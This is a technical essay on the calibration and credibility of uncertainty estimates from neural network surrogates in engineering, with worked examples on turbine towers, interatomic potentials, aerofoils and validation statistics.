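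Classifiers with ReLU units have a further problem far from the data, which Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions and computes a linear function, plus a constant, in each. If one multiplies an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, the raw score for class $k$ is

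$$z_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k\cdot x) + a_k$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed. Unless two classes have exactly the same slopes, the gap between the highest score and the others grows in proportion to $\alpha$, for almost every direction $x$. Softmax turns a growing gap into a confidence that approaches 100%.

A faulty amplifier on a turbine could raise a network's confidence by multiplying every sensor reading by the same factor. Suppose the score for "blade intact" exceeds the score for "blade cracked" by 0.4 times that factor. When the readings are 5 times too large, the gap is 2 and the confidence is 88%. When they are 20 times too large, the gap is 8 and the confidence is 99.97%. Temperature scaling only slows this rise. With a temperature of 2, the network still reaches 99.97% when the readings are 40 times too large.

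The theorem needs inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not directly cover images, whose pixel values have a maximum. It may be more relevant to sensor readings, if the software does not cap them. Hein and colleagues also prove that radial basis function networks, which compare each input with stored examples, give nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that a ReLU classifier can get similar protection from a suitably designed extra class, which scores higher than the original classes when the input is far from the data.

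A surrogate that predicts a load has no softmax, but if it uses ReLU units, its prediction and the signal from which it computes its variance also follow straight lines far from the training data. The slope at the edge of the data determines whether that signal rises or falls, so the predicted noise may shrink in higher waves as easily as it grows.

### Distance-aware models

One way to handle distribution shift is to make uncertainty depend explicitly on how far an input is from the training data. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes such distance-aware methods as common. A Gaussian process with the usual settings already works this way, because its error bars widen between and beyond the data points. This is harder for a neural network because its inner layers may turn an unfamiliar input into almost the same features as a familiar one, a problem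 called feature collapse.

The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) limits the weights of each layer in a network so that inputs far apart remain roughly far apart as features, and it replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, SNGP matches a deep ensemble in calibration and in detecting unfamiliar inputs, with little more computation than running one network. They add that SNGP does not capture the differences between separately trained solutions, which an ensemble measures.

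How well uncertainty estimates detect shifted inputs depends on how unfamiliar the inputs are. *Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification In Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Processes* (2026) trained SNGP on one collection of microscope images and tested how well it detected images from six others. Its detection score was between 0.85 and 0.96 for five of them, but only 0.45 for the collection most similar to the training images.

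Measuring distance without changing the rest of the network has given weaker results. Ovadia and colleagues put a Gaussian process on the last layer of an ordinary network and found it no better than their other last-layer methods. Roschewitz and colleagues tried a correction that adjusts the temperature according to how far an image's features are from those of known images. It helped considerably with mammograms, made calibration worse in some tests on tissue samples, and had little effect on many other tasks.

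The satellite study offers a possible explanation. When Lehmann and colleagues corrupted the pictures, the features of the networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images changed less than those of the networks pretrained on everyday photographs. The satellite networks lost just as much accuracy but were more overconfident, perhaps because a classifier that receives nearly the same features produces nearly the same confidence. Lehmann and colleagues stress that the link between stable features and overconfidence is a correlation. It also had an exception, since one network whose features hardly changed was the least prone to confident errors.

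Feature collapse is less of a concern for the tower surrogate, because an engineer can measure distance from the training data directly in wind speed and wave height. Someone still has to decide how much uncertainty each extra metre of wave height adds. A Gaussian process can learn that rate from simulations of waves up to 6 metres, but the rate may be wrong for waves that reach the deck. The same objection applies to the prior of a Bayesian neural network.

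*Distance-Aware Error for Spline Networks* (2025) calculates a worst-case error, rather than a probability, that grows with distance from the training data. The bound requires a limit on how fast the true function can change. If the load is 100 meganewton-metres at a wave height of 6 metres and can't rise by more than 20 per metre, it is at most 180 at 10 metres. The range may be too wide to be useful, but engineers can debate the limit of 20 on physical grounds, which they can't do with a prior over network weights.

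### Staying inside the validation domain

The other reply is that nobody should use a network where its estimates are untested. The frameworks already discourage this, and NASA requires a warning when an analyst goes beyond the validated range. If the team uses the surrogate only in conditions where someone has compared it with measurements, the team can check the intervals there directly, and the studies of heavy corruption matter much less.

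To follow this rule, the team must be able to tell whether a new case is inside the domain. With one input, that means comparing two numbers. With several inputs, checking each range separately misses unusual combinations, such as a 4-metre swell in a light wind when every validated case with 4-metre waves also had a strong wind.

A distance check can catch such combinations, but it gets less sensitive as the number of inputs grows. Suppose the inputs are independent, each follows a bell curve, and the engineer has scaled them to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The check adds up the squares of all the inputs and raises an alarm if the total is higher than in 95% of ordinary cases. Now let the wave height be five standard deviations above its mean, which adds 25 to the total, while the other inputs are ordinary:

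| Number of inputs | Alarm threshold | Typical total with the extreme wave | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9.5 | 28 | 100% |
| 100 | 124.3 | 124 | about 47% |

With 100 inputs, ordinary variation in the other 99 hides the extreme wave about half the time. A range check on wave height would catch it, but nobody can write a separate check for every combination of inputs that might matter.

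The data are also sparse. If a surrogate had ten inputs, a grid with just three values of each would need 59,049 simulations, so 25,515 would be too few. A hundred field measurements would not cover even two values of each. Most new cases would be far from any measurement, and the team would have to judge which gaps are harmless. Validation between measurements is only as reliable as the assumption that the load varies smoothly there.

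Some of these difficulties are milder for engineers than for people who classify photographs. A tower surrogate whose inputs are wind speed, wave height, wave period and direction has only four dimensions, so the team can plot the validated conditions two inputs at a time. Physical knowledge may also show that two inputs matter only through their ratio. But a surrogate that receives a whole wind record has thousands of inputs, and the team then faces much the same difficulties as people who classify photographs.

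To detect such inputs, researchers have used a network's internal features, for example by measuring the distance to the nearest training cases. Lehmann and colleagues consider these signals more promising than the network's own confidence, but say it is still an open question whether they lead to better-calibrated predictions under shift. Another option is to use models that estimate how probable an input is, although Hein and colleagues cite work in which such models gave high probability to inputs unlike their training data.

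These detectors normally compare a case with the training data, but the validation domain covers only cases that have been checked against measurements. If the training set includes simulated storms of a size nobody has measured, a detector will not flag a real storm of that size. The team would have to make the detector compare new cases with the validated ones instead, and there may be too few of those to set a threshold.

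Checking the inputs can't reveal a change in something the network doesn't receive as an input. If marine growth thickens the submerged parts of the platform and increases the drag, the load may rise while the wind and wave readings stay well inside the validated range. The team would find out only by measuring the load again.

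## How reliable are the estimates for neural networks that model physical systems?

Tests on photographs are a poor guide to how well uncertainty estimates work for a physical system such as a turbine tower. Researchers have also tested the estimates on networks that replace or complete a physical calculation, which are much closer to the models that credibility frameworks are meant for.

### Forces between atoms

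An interatomic potential is a model that takes the positions of a group of atoms and returns their energy and the force on each one. The reference values usually come from density functional theory (DFT), an approximate quantum-mechanical calculation. DFT is too slow for long simulations, so materials scientists train a network on DFT results and run the network instead. Repeating a DFT calculation with the same inputs gives practically the same result, so the training data contain almost no aleatory uncertainty.

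Kahle and Zipoli (2021), in *On the Quality of Uncertainty Estimates from Neural Network Potential Ensembles*, checked whether the spread of an ensemble matches its error. For each of three materials they trained eight networks from different seeds. They then compared the standard deviation of the predicted forces with the actual errors, including errors on arrangements of atoms outside the training range. The aluminium training data, for instance, stopped at 1,000 kelvin, and one test set came from 1,500 kelvin. The table gives the number by which one has to multiply the standard deviation to cover the errors:

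| Material | To cover 90% of errors | To cover all errors |
|---|---|---|
| Aluminium surface | 14 | 62 |
| Liquid water | 7.7 | No number is large enough |
| Benzene molecule | 1.4 | 8.2 |

If the errors followed a bell curve of the stated width, multiplying that width by about 1.6 would cover 90% of them. The benzene ensemble's error bars were therefore about right, while the aluminium ensemble's were eight or nine times too narrow. For water, the eight networks sometimes agreed completely on a wrong force, so the estimated uncertainty was zero and multiplying it by any factor could not cover the error.

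Kahle and Zipoli used a different type of network for benzene, so either the material or the network could explain the better result. They advise calibrating the spread for every system and architecture. A calibration factor that worked for one surrogate may be badly wrong for another.

Kahle and Zipoli also studied a problem small enough to plot, the energy of two atoms at varying distances, with ten training points. Outside the training range, all eight networks made nearly the same errors. Giving each hidden unit a randomly chosen activation function made the predictions spread out more. A Bayesian network sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did best, because its uncertainty rose steeply outside the training range and slightly where the data were sparse. But this is weak evidence about networks of a practical size, because the network had only 64 hidden units and they sampled a sharpened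 posterior with a temperature of 0.05.

In *Single-model uncertainty quantification in neural network potentials*, Tan, Urata and colleagues (2023) asked whether a single network could replace an ensemble, which took about five times as much computation to train. They tried three alternatives: a learned variance, deep evidential regression, and a Gaussian mixture model that measures how far an input's internal features lie from those of the training data. No method was best in every test. Evidential regression did well on small organic molecules when the test cases resembled the training cases. The ensemble and the mixture model did better on ammonia, where the networks had trained on 78 low-energy shapes and the test shapes had up to 20 times as much energy.

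These findings are more favourable to ensembles than Kahle and Zipoli's, partly because the two studies measured different things. Two of Tan and colleagues' four measures depend only on ranking, and a third rescales the uncertainties first, so these three measures don't test the size of the error bars.

Tan and colleagues also tested whether simulations driven by the networks stayed physically possible. At first, 50% of the ammonia simulations did with the ensemble, 42% with evidential regression, 33% with the mixture model and 25% with the learned variance. The ensemble probably led partly because it predicted forces more accurately, and not only because of its uncertainty estimate. The researchers then used each method to find 40 shapes with very uncertain predictions and added them to that method's training data. The share of simulations that stayed physically possible rose by 52 percentage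 points with the mixture model and by roughly 30 to 40 with the others, but only the ensemble then predicted the energy barrier of a reaction accurately.

These data have almost no noise, but the learned variance still ranked errors accurately for inputs within the training range, so here too it must have contained the network's own errors. A team that labelled this variance aleatory, meaning due to noise in the data, would mislabel nearly all of it.

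### When the model is too simple for its data

More data should reduce epistemic uncertainty, but it can't remove the error of a model whose form is wrong. Swinburne and Perez (2024), in *Parameter uncertainties for imperfect surrogate models in the low-noise regime*, show that ordinary Bayesian fitting ignores this error. Suppose an engineer models the tower load as a fixed number $a$ times the wave height $x$. With noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and a weak prior, the uncertainty about $a$ after fitting is

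$$\mathrm{Var}(a) = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sum_n x_n^2}$$

Every new simulation adds to the sum, so the variance falls towards zero. But suppose the simulated loads are 30, 68 and 114 meganewton-metres in waves of 2, 4 and 6 metres. These are 15, 17 and 19 per metre of wave height, so no single value of $a$ fits all three. The best fit is about 18.1, which predicts 36 in 2-metre waves instead of 30. With thousands more simulations at the same three heights, the engineer would become almost certain of 18.1, but the prediction would be just as wrong.

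Swinburne and Perez propose a method called POPS (pointwise optimal parameter sets):

1. Fit the model to all the data.
2. For each training example, find the parameters that reproduce that example exactly and fit the rest as well as possible.
3. Find a box in the space of parameters that contains all of these settings.
4. Draw random settings from the box, and use the lowest and highest predictions as bounds.

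The method allows for error in the model's form only to the extent that the error shows up in the training data. In the wave example, the exact fits are 15, 17 and 19, so the box runs from 15 to 19. This gives bounds of 75 and 95 in 5-metre waves, and 150 and 190 in 10-metre waves. If the load follows the same curve as the three simulations, $x(13+x)$, it is 90 in 5-metre waves, which is within the bounds, and 230 in 10-metre waves, which is above them.

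Perez, Subramanyam and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Misspecified Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials*, applied POPS to a model of tungsten trained on 7,000 energies and 122,853 force components. On held-out data, the bounds from 500 sampled models missed 2.1% of the energies and 3.3% of the forces. The researchers then propagated the uncertainty to properties that the training data did not contain and recalculated each with DFT. The bounds contained the DFT value for every property in the table, though the standard deviation was sometimes too large:

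| Property | Average error ÷ stated standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Energy of different crystal structures | 1.21 |
| Volume of those structures | 0.52 |
| Resistance to compression | 0.89 |
| Energy of an extra atom in the crystal | 0.99 |
| Energy of a surface | 0.24 |

The ratio would be about 0.8 for a bell curve of the right width. This is a demanding test because engineers usually care about a quantity computed from many predictions, not the individual predictions. However, the tungsten model is not a neural network. It is linear in its parameters and has far fewer parameters than training examples, and POPS relies on both properties.

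Perez and colleagues extended the method to a large network, MACE-MPA-0, by adding a linear correction to its 256 internal features. Across 89 chemical elements, 1% of test energies fell outside the bounds. The extension treats only the correction as uncertain and keeps the network's earlier layers fixed, as the last-layer Laplace approximation does.

The bounds can also be too wide. Simmons, Swinburne and colleagues (2026), in *Physics Informed Priors for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials with Uncertainty Quantification*, found this for the stiffness of aluminium when they applied POPS to the last layer of a flexible network. They narrowed the range by requiring every sampled model to agree with the measured stiffness to within 1%. With a simpler model they required the crystal to be stable, and only 7.2% of the 418 settings they drew from the box passed. An engineer can defend such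 restrictions on physical grounds, but agreement with the measured stiffness no longer tests the model once the team has required it.

### Planning with a learned model

A simulation of moving atoms feeds each prediction back into the network as part of the next input, so errors can build up. Learned dynamics models work the same way. They predict the next state of a machine from its present state and a proposed action, and a planner searches for the sequence of actions with the best predicted result. The search tends to favour actions whose results the model overestimates, which is a particular danger where training data are thin. One remedy is to subtract a multiple of the ensemble's spread $u$ from the predicted reward $r$:

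$$r_{\text{penalised}} = r - \lambda u$$

Suppose a turbine controller scores each blade setting by its predicted gain minus $\lambda$ times its spread. A familiar setting has a predicted gain of 10 kilowatts and a spread of 1, and an unfamiliar one has a predicted gain of 16 and a spread of 3. With $\lambda = 2$, the scores are 8 and 10, so the controller picks the unfamiliar setting. With $\lambda = 4$, they are 6 and 4, so it picks the familiar one.

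The right $\lambda$ depends on how much larger the errors are than the spread. In Kahle and Zipoli's tests, the factor that covered 90% of errors varied tenfold between materials. If it varies as much between the states a planner can reach, no single $\lambda$ will suit them all. The designer can still tune $\lambda$ by testing the controller on a simulator or a real turbine. The penalty is therefore useful for control even if $u$ has the wrong scale, but a reviewer still can't treat $u$ as an error bar.

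### Neural operators

A neural operator takes a function as its input and returns another function. For example, it might take the temperature along a rod now and return the temperature along the rod a minute later. Engineers use these networks as fast substitutes for programs that solve partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as heat and pressure vary in space and time.

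Mouli, Maddix and colleagues (2024) found in *Using Uncertainty Quantification to Characterize and Improve Out-of-Domain Learning for PDEs* that several uncertainty methods failed on inputs even moderately outside the training range, although the neural operators were accurate inside it. According to *Active Learning for Neural PDE Solvers* (2024), one of the methods that failed was a Bayesian neural operator. Ensembles did better. The spread of their predictions correlated well with the error and identified the regions where the error was high. To get a similar effect with less computation, Mouli and colleagues gave one network several outputs and encouraged them to differ.

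Other researchers have used conformal prediction to get intervals of the right size. *Randomized neural operator for parametric PDEs with fast training* (2026) used 300 calibration cases for each of four problems, including fluid flow and heat, and coverage stayed close to the stated level. *Fourier Neural Operators Explained* (2025) describes a version in which a second network predicts the error at each location and conformal calibration rescales that prediction.

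A guarantee for a whole field needs two tolerances. *Conformal Uncertainty Quantification Guarantees for Neural Operators* (2026) aims for a band that contains the true solution at a chosen share of locations, with a chosen probability over inputs drawn from a fixed distribution. If an operator predicts the pressure at 1,000 equally weighted points on a wing and the chosen share is 95%, the band can miss 50 points, which could be the 50 around the pressure peak that determines the design. *Structure-Aware Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification for Neural Operator PDE Surrogates* (2026) warns that even fairly narrow bands with high coverage can fail to follow the pattern of the errors. The conformal guarantee also doesn't extend to the distribution shifts that Mouli and colleagues studied.

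### A surrogate for lift and drag

A credibility assessment has to combine the network's uncertainty with every other possible source of error. Jared Kirsch, Rider and Fathi (2024), in *Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Surrogate Model Predictions*, worked through an example with the NACA 0012, a symmetric wing section that engineers often use as a test case. Their network predicts the lift and drag coefficients from the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and the Reynolds number, which is the ratio of inertial to viscous forces in the air.

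They trained the network on flow simulations at three Reynolds numbers and at angles from −10° to 10°, then compared it with NASA's wind-tunnel measurements. For the comparison they followed ASME VVUQ 20, a standard for validating simulations of fluid flow and heat transfer. It defines the error as the prediction minus the measurement, $E = S - D$, and combines the uncertainties in that comparison as the square root of a sum of squares. Kirsch and colleagues added a term for the surrogate:

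$$U_{\text{val}} = \sqrt{U_{\text{num}}^2 + U_{\text{input}}^2 + U_D^2 + U_{\text{surr}}^2}$$

They estimated three of the four terms:

- **Numerical uncertainty, $U_{\text{num}}$.** They ran the simulation on three meshes, each twice as fine as the one before, and calculated how much the result might still change with further refinement.
- **Experimental uncertainty, $U_D$.** The wind-tunnel report gave no full error estimate, so they used the difference between repeated readings near 0°, which was at most 0.0002 for drag and 0.004 for the force from which they took the lift.
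- **Surrogate uncertainty, $U_{\text{surr}}$.** They ran the training 100 times, which gave three to seven predictions at each angle, and took the largest prediction minus the average.
- **Input uncertainty, $U_{\text{input}}$.** They left this out for lack of time and resources, and said it could be significant.

The numerical term comes from a formula called the grid convergence index. If $f_1$ is the result on the finest mesh and $f_2$ the result on the next,

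$$U_{\text{num}} = F_s\,\frac{|f_2-f_1|}{2^p-1}$$

Here $p$ measures how quickly the results converge, and $F_s$ is a safety factor of 1.25 or 3. Suppose the drag coefficient is 0.0100 on the finest mesh and 0.0108 on the next, with $p=2$ and a safety factor of 3. Then $U_{\text{num}}$ is 0.0008. If the uncertainty is 0.0002 for the experiment and 0.0004 for the surrogate, the combined uncertainty is about 0.0009. If the prediction exceeds the measurement by 0.0015, then by the standard the model-form error is between 0.0006 and 0.0024. This range excludes zero, so the model itself must be partly wrong.

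Kirsch and colleagues found that their surrogate's error was below 20% over most of the range, except for lift near 0°, where the lift is close to zero. But the error was usually larger than the uncertainty could explain, and most of the measurements fell outside the intervals around the surrogate's predictions. The surrogate's error closely followed the simulation's, so most of it came from the simulation. The surrogate was about as accurate at a fourth Reynolds number, between two of those in the training data, as at the other three.

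Misses like these can occur even when a team applies the standard correctly, because $U_{\text{val}}$ describes how precisely the comparison can reveal the model's error and deliberately leaves that error out. A designer who used it as an error bar for the drag would therefore be overconfident. The surrogate term is also too small for the 95% confidence the standard calls for. If the runs follow a bell curve, the largest of three to seven predictions typically exceeds the average by 0.8 to 1.4 standard deviations, whereas 95% confidence needs about 2. Correcting this would change little here, because the simulation's error is larger.

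In slides about the study, Kirsch, Fathi and Rider (2024), in *Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-based Surrogate Model Prediction*, list the PCMM elements they used, in Acquesta's version for machine learning, but assign no levels. The following rating is therefore an interpretation of their published evidence:

| Requirement | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Mostly met | The study names numerical, input, experimental and surrogate uncertainty, and estimates model-form error |
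| Quantify | Partly met | It gives no value for input uncertainty |
| Classify | Not met | It doesn't sort its sources into aleatory and epistemic |
| Propagate | Partly met | It combines uncertainties at the output, but runs no uncertain inputs through the model |
| Show soundness | Partly met | It includes mesh refinement and repeated cross-validation, but relies on a rough surrogate term |

On NASA's scale for uncertainty characterization, this evidence would reach level 1. That level requires only a description of the input uncertainties in words, and the study mentions the turbulence of the incoming air and the coefficients of the turbulence model. On PCMM's scale, the evidence would get about 0.5, because level 1 requires propagation. A lenient assessor might count the 100 training runs as propagation and give it a 1. The evidence cannot reach level 2 on either scale without a classification.

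The team could raise the rating with fairly little effort. The angle and the Reynolds number are inputs to the network, so the team could run it on thousands of slightly different values of each in seconds. The turbulence of the incoming air is not an input, so the team would need new simulations to find out how much it matters.

### A network inside an epidemic model

Some networks correct a simulation's equations instead of replacing them. Acquesta's example is a model of an epidemic that divides the population into groups, such as people who are susceptible, infected or recovered. The basic equations are known to leave out part of what happens, for instance the effect of quarantine, and a network can learn the missing part from data. A simple version for the number of infected people $I$ is

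$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \beta\,\frac{S}{N}\,I - \gamma I - q_w I$$

where $S$ is the number of susceptible people, $N$ is the whole population, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are the rates of infection and recovery, and $q_w$ is the output of a network with weights $w$. The equations keep what experts know about epidemics, and the correction can reduce model-form error. In return, as Acquesta notes, the network brings uncertainties of its own, which the team has to combine with those already in the equations.

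The team can't estimate these separately and add them up, because the network can compensate for a wrong parameter. Early in an epidemic almost everyone is susceptible, so infections grow at a rate of about $\beta - \gamma - q_w$. Suppose the data show growth of 10% a day and $\gamma$ is 0.1. Then $\beta = 0.3$ with $q_w = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.4$ with $q_w = 0.2$ both fit perfectly. If $q_w$ stays the same, then once half the population is no longer susceptible, the first pair predicts a decline of 5% a day and the second a decline of 10%. The team would miss this difference if it fixed $\beta$ and varied only the network's weights, and if it varied $\beta$ and $q_w$ independently, it would include combinations that contradict the early data.

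Mathematicians have proved that a large enough network can approximate practically any continuous correction. Acquesta points out that this is not enough in practice because training can get stuck in a poor solution. She presents combining uncertainties as a challenge and reports no test of a method for doing so.

### The network's error and the simulator's error

The error of a surrogate's prediction has two parts:

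$$\text{prediction} - \text{reality} = (\text{prediction} - \text{simulation}) + (\text{simulation} - \text{reality})$$

The team can measure the surrogate's error relative to the simulation wherever the simulation runs, which is a large advantage over people who classify photographs or medical scans. The team can test the tower surrogate in 10-metre waves by running 99 new simulations of such storms and using them for conformal calibration. The resulting interval will contain the simulated load in 90% of similar storms, without relying on an ensemble's spread or a prior. If a simulation takes a day and the team can run ten at once, this takes ten days. When the team has used the surrogate to choose one design out of thousands, it can simulate that design once to check whether the surrogate's prediction was too favourable.

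A team uses a surrogate because it can't run the full simulation for every case, so it still relies on the surrogate's uncertainty estimates between the cases it has checked. An ensemble that ranks errors correctly but misjudges their size can still help the team choose which case to simulate next. In Kahle and Zipoli's tests, however, choosing cases by the ensemble's spread was clearly better than choosing them at random for water but hardly better for aluminium.

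None of this affects the second part, because every new run repeats the simulation's errors. Materials scientists have the same problem with DFT, which many of them treat as the truth. Simmons and colleagues point out that DFT requires a choice between several approximations, and each gives different forces for the same atoms. The tungsten bounds in Perez and colleagues' tests contained the DFT values, but this doesn't show that they would contain measured values.

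For the NACA 0012, the surrogate was sometimes closer to the measurements than the simulation was, but only because it happened to deviate from the simulation in the right direction, which a team can't count on. Kirsch and colleagues suggest correcting the surrogate for the simulation's known bias, which requires measurements at enough conditions to learn how the bias varies. In a follow-up, *Wholistic Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Surrogate Model in an Aerodynamics Application*, Kirsch, Rider and Fathi estimate the validation error across a wider range of conditions and check the estimate at points they held back. The same check would work for the tower if the team had load measurements from enough different sea states.

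## How accurate must an uncertainty estimate be to count as adequate?

Suppose the team has measured tower loads in a range of sea states and compares them with the surrogate's intervals. The match will not be perfect, so someone has to decide how large a mismatch is acceptable. Whether the intervals pass can depend on which score the team uses, and with few measurements, poor intervals can pass by chance.

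### Scores that disagree

Besides the expected calibration error (ECE) and coverage, researchers often report the log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability density that a prediction gave to the true value, averaged over the test cases. They usually flip its sign so that lower is better. For a bell curve, the negative log-likelihood equals the loss that each member of a deep ensemble minimises in training, plus the constant $\log(2\pi)/2$.

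The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the whole predicted distribution with the true value. If $F(z)$ is the predicted probability that the load is at most $z$, then

$$\mathrm{CRPS} = \int \bigl(F(z) - \mathbf{1}[z \ge y]\bigr)^2\,dz$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if $z$ is at least $y$ and 0 otherwise. The CRPS has the same units as the load, and for a prediction that consists of a single number it equals the absolute error.

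The negative log-likelihood and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) are both proper scores, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true distribution. But the log-likelihood penalises overconfidence much more heavily. For a Gaussian forecast with a standard deviation of 1, doubling the error from 6 to 12 raises the squared-error term of the negative log-likelihood from 18 to 72, but raises the CRPS only from about 5.4 to 11.4.

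An invented example shows how this can change the ranking. Three surrogates predict the same loads, and half of the test cases are calm seas and half are storms. The prediction errors have a standard deviation of 2 meganewton-metres in calm seas and 10 in storms. Surrogate A outputs a standard deviation of 7.2 for every case. Surrogate B outputs 1 in calm seas and 5 in storms, which is half the correct value in both. Surrogate C outputs the correct values.

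| Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the 90% intervals | 88% | 59% | 90% |
| Average width of those intervals | 23.7 | 9.9 | 19.7 |
| Negative log-likelihood | 3.39 | 3.72 | 2.92 |
| CRPS | 3.84 | 3.66 | 3.39 |
| Stated uncertainty rises with the size of the errors | No | Yes | Yes |

Both proper scores rank C first, as they should. A does better than B on coverage and log-likelihood, while B does better on the CRPS and the correlation between uncertainty and error. B's intervals are also narrower, but that is an advantage only if their coverage is right. B is the better choice for a team deciding which sea state to simulate next. Variance scaling could also fix B, but not A, whose intervals cover nearly all the loads in calm seas and only 76% in storms.

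Published comparisons contain such reversals too. In the 2019 benchmark by Ovadia and colleagues, the ensemble's median ECE on shifted advert records was slightly worse than a single network's, but the ensemble had the best Brier score at most levels of shift. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. A reader who saw only the ECE would conclude that the ensemble had not helped on the adverts.

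### What the expected calibration error misses

The ECE can disagree with the Brier score because the ECE ignores how well a model tells cases apart. Suppose 90% of turbine blades are intact. A model that gives every blade a 90% chance of being intact has an ECE of zero but is useless for finding the cracked ones.

Another network separates the blades into two groups. It gives 85% of the blades a 0.95 chance of being intact, and 99% of those blades are intact. It gives the rest a 0.45 chance, and 39% of those are intact. Its ECE of 0.043 is worse than the useless model's, but its Brier score of 0.046 is about half the useless model's 0.09.

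The expected calibration error (ECE) also depends on how the analyst groups the predictions. Suppose a network makes 100 predictions with 95% confidence and gets 85 right, then makes 100 with 85% confidence and gets 95 right. If the two sets fall in different groups, the ECE is 0.10. If one group covers all confidences from 0.8 to 1, its average confidence and its accuracy are both 0.90, and the ECE is zero. With narrower groups, fewer of these errors cancel out, but each group contains fewer predictions.

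Small groups also make the ECE too high. Consider a perfectly calibrated network whose 200 test predictions, with confidences between 0.5 and 1, fall evenly into ten groups of 20. At a confidence of 0.8, we would expect 16 correct answers in a group, but 14 or 18 would be unremarkable, and either gives a gap of 0.1. Gaps in opposite directions can't cancel because the ECE uses their absolute size. On average, this network would get an ECE of about 0.07, in the middle of the range that Guo and colleagues reported for uncorrected networks. With 20,000 predictions, it would be 0.007.

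A team can use a short simulation to estimate how large the expected calibration error (ECE) would be by chance if the network were perfectly calibrated. The team draws random outcomes from the network's predicted probabilities, computes the ECE, and repeats this a thousand times. If the real ECE is no higher than most of the simulated ones, the test gives no evidence of miscalibration, though 200 cases may be too few to detect it.

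### How many cases a test needs

Coverage is easier to interpret than the ECE, but it takes a surprising number of cases to measure. If an interval's true coverage is $c$, the number of independent cases needed to estimate it to within a margin $d$, with 95% confidence, is roughly

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,c\,(1-c)}{d^2}$$

For 95% coverage and a margin of one percentage point, this gives 3.84 × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.0001, or about 1,825 cases. A margin of two points requires 457 cases, and a margin of five requires 73. If one simulation takes a day and the team can run ten at once, 1,825 simulations take half a year. Few teams could measure that many loads on real towers.

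With real measurements, the team is more likely to have a few dozen cases or fewer. Suppose all $n$ measurements fall inside the intervals. The lowest coverage consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is $0.05^{1/n}$:

| Independent cases, all covered | Coverage the team can claim |
|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

So a perfect record in 20 experiments does not establish that a 95% interval deserves its label. It does not even establish 90%.

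A team might instead adopt a simple rule, such as accepting a 90% interval if it contains at least 18 of 20 measurements. If the true coverage is only 80%, the chance of passing is

$$\binom{20}{18}0.8^{18}\,0.2^2 + 20\times 0.8^{19}\times 0.2 + 0.8^{20} \approx 0.21$$

Under this rule, an interval with a stated coverage of 90% but a true coverage of 80% passes about a fifth of the time, and one with a true coverage of exactly 90% fails about a third of the time. With 200 cases and a pass mark of 172, each of these errors happens less than 3% of the time.

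All these figures assume independent cases. Bellini and colleagues simulated each wind condition with five turbulence patterns. If the surrogate is inaccurate for a condition, it may miss the load under all five. In the worst case, where the five predictions always succeed or fail together, 1,825 simulations provide as much evidence about coverage as 365 independent ones. Strain-gauge loads from successive minutes of the same storm have the same problem.

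A small sample may also be unrepresentative. NASA's handbook warns that small sets of historical data typically underestimate the true variability. Its example is a driver who times a journey only on a few sunny days and never measures the effect of rain. Similarly, a tower surrogate's intervals would look better than they are if they were checked only against field measurements from one mild winter.

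Even with conformal prediction, the team needs new cases to check that they are of the same kind as the calibration cases. To check coverage separately in ordinary seas and storms, it needs a full sample for each.

### What official texts ask for

"Acceptable uncertainty" can mean a limit on how uncertain the prediction may be, such as an interval no wider than 20 meganewton-metres. It can also mean a limit on how wrong the interval itself may be, such as a requirement that a 90% interval cover between 88% and 92% of the loads. Official texts give much more guidance on the first limit than on the second.

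NASA leaves the acceptable level to each project. Under its standard, project management defines the acceptance criteria. A technical authority, to whom NASA delegates oversight as a check on management, approves these criteria and sets the credibility levels the model should reach. If the model falls short of a criterion, the team reports this as a caveat with its results, but the shortfall does not automatically rule out using the model.

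The handbook is firmer about timing, and says the team should settle the criteria for a good match and the allowed uncertainties before validation testing starts, so that the results don't influence what the team considers acceptable. This risk is greatest when money or time is short. For example, a team that had planned to require 90% coverage might lower the requirement to 80% after seeing that result.

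The handbook suggests plotting the model's results and the measurements with their uncertainty bounds, and first checking that the two sets of bounds overlap significantly. Statistical tests then give a more reliable answer. The handbook gives 99% confidence that the error is below 1% as an example of a demanding criterion, but does not recommend that level for any particular use.

Overlap alone is a poor test of an uncertainty estimate, because a wider interval passes more easily. If a surrogate predicts a load between 0 and 200 meganewton-metres, its bounds will overlap any measurement. NASA's definition of a validated model excludes intervals that are too wide to be useful by requiring the match to lie within accepted bounds of uncertainty, but it doesn't set a minimum coverage or require any of the scores above.

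ASME's VVUQ 70 subcommittee is working on a framework for machine-learned models. Its chair, Joshua Kaizer of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, outlined a proposal in *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited* (Kaizer, 2025). The proposal covers models that predict physical values, which would include a tower surrogate. It starts from axioms that must hold for a model to be credible, and an assessor decides whether each one can reasonably be demonstrated.

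Kaizer treats a physics-based model as a special case of a data-driven one, in which engineers have knowledge beyond the current data. The same framework should therefore work for both. His outline doesn't specify a score, a threshold or a test under distribution shift. Machine Design, an engineering magazine, lists artificial intelligence and machine learning among the areas for which ASME is still developing standards.

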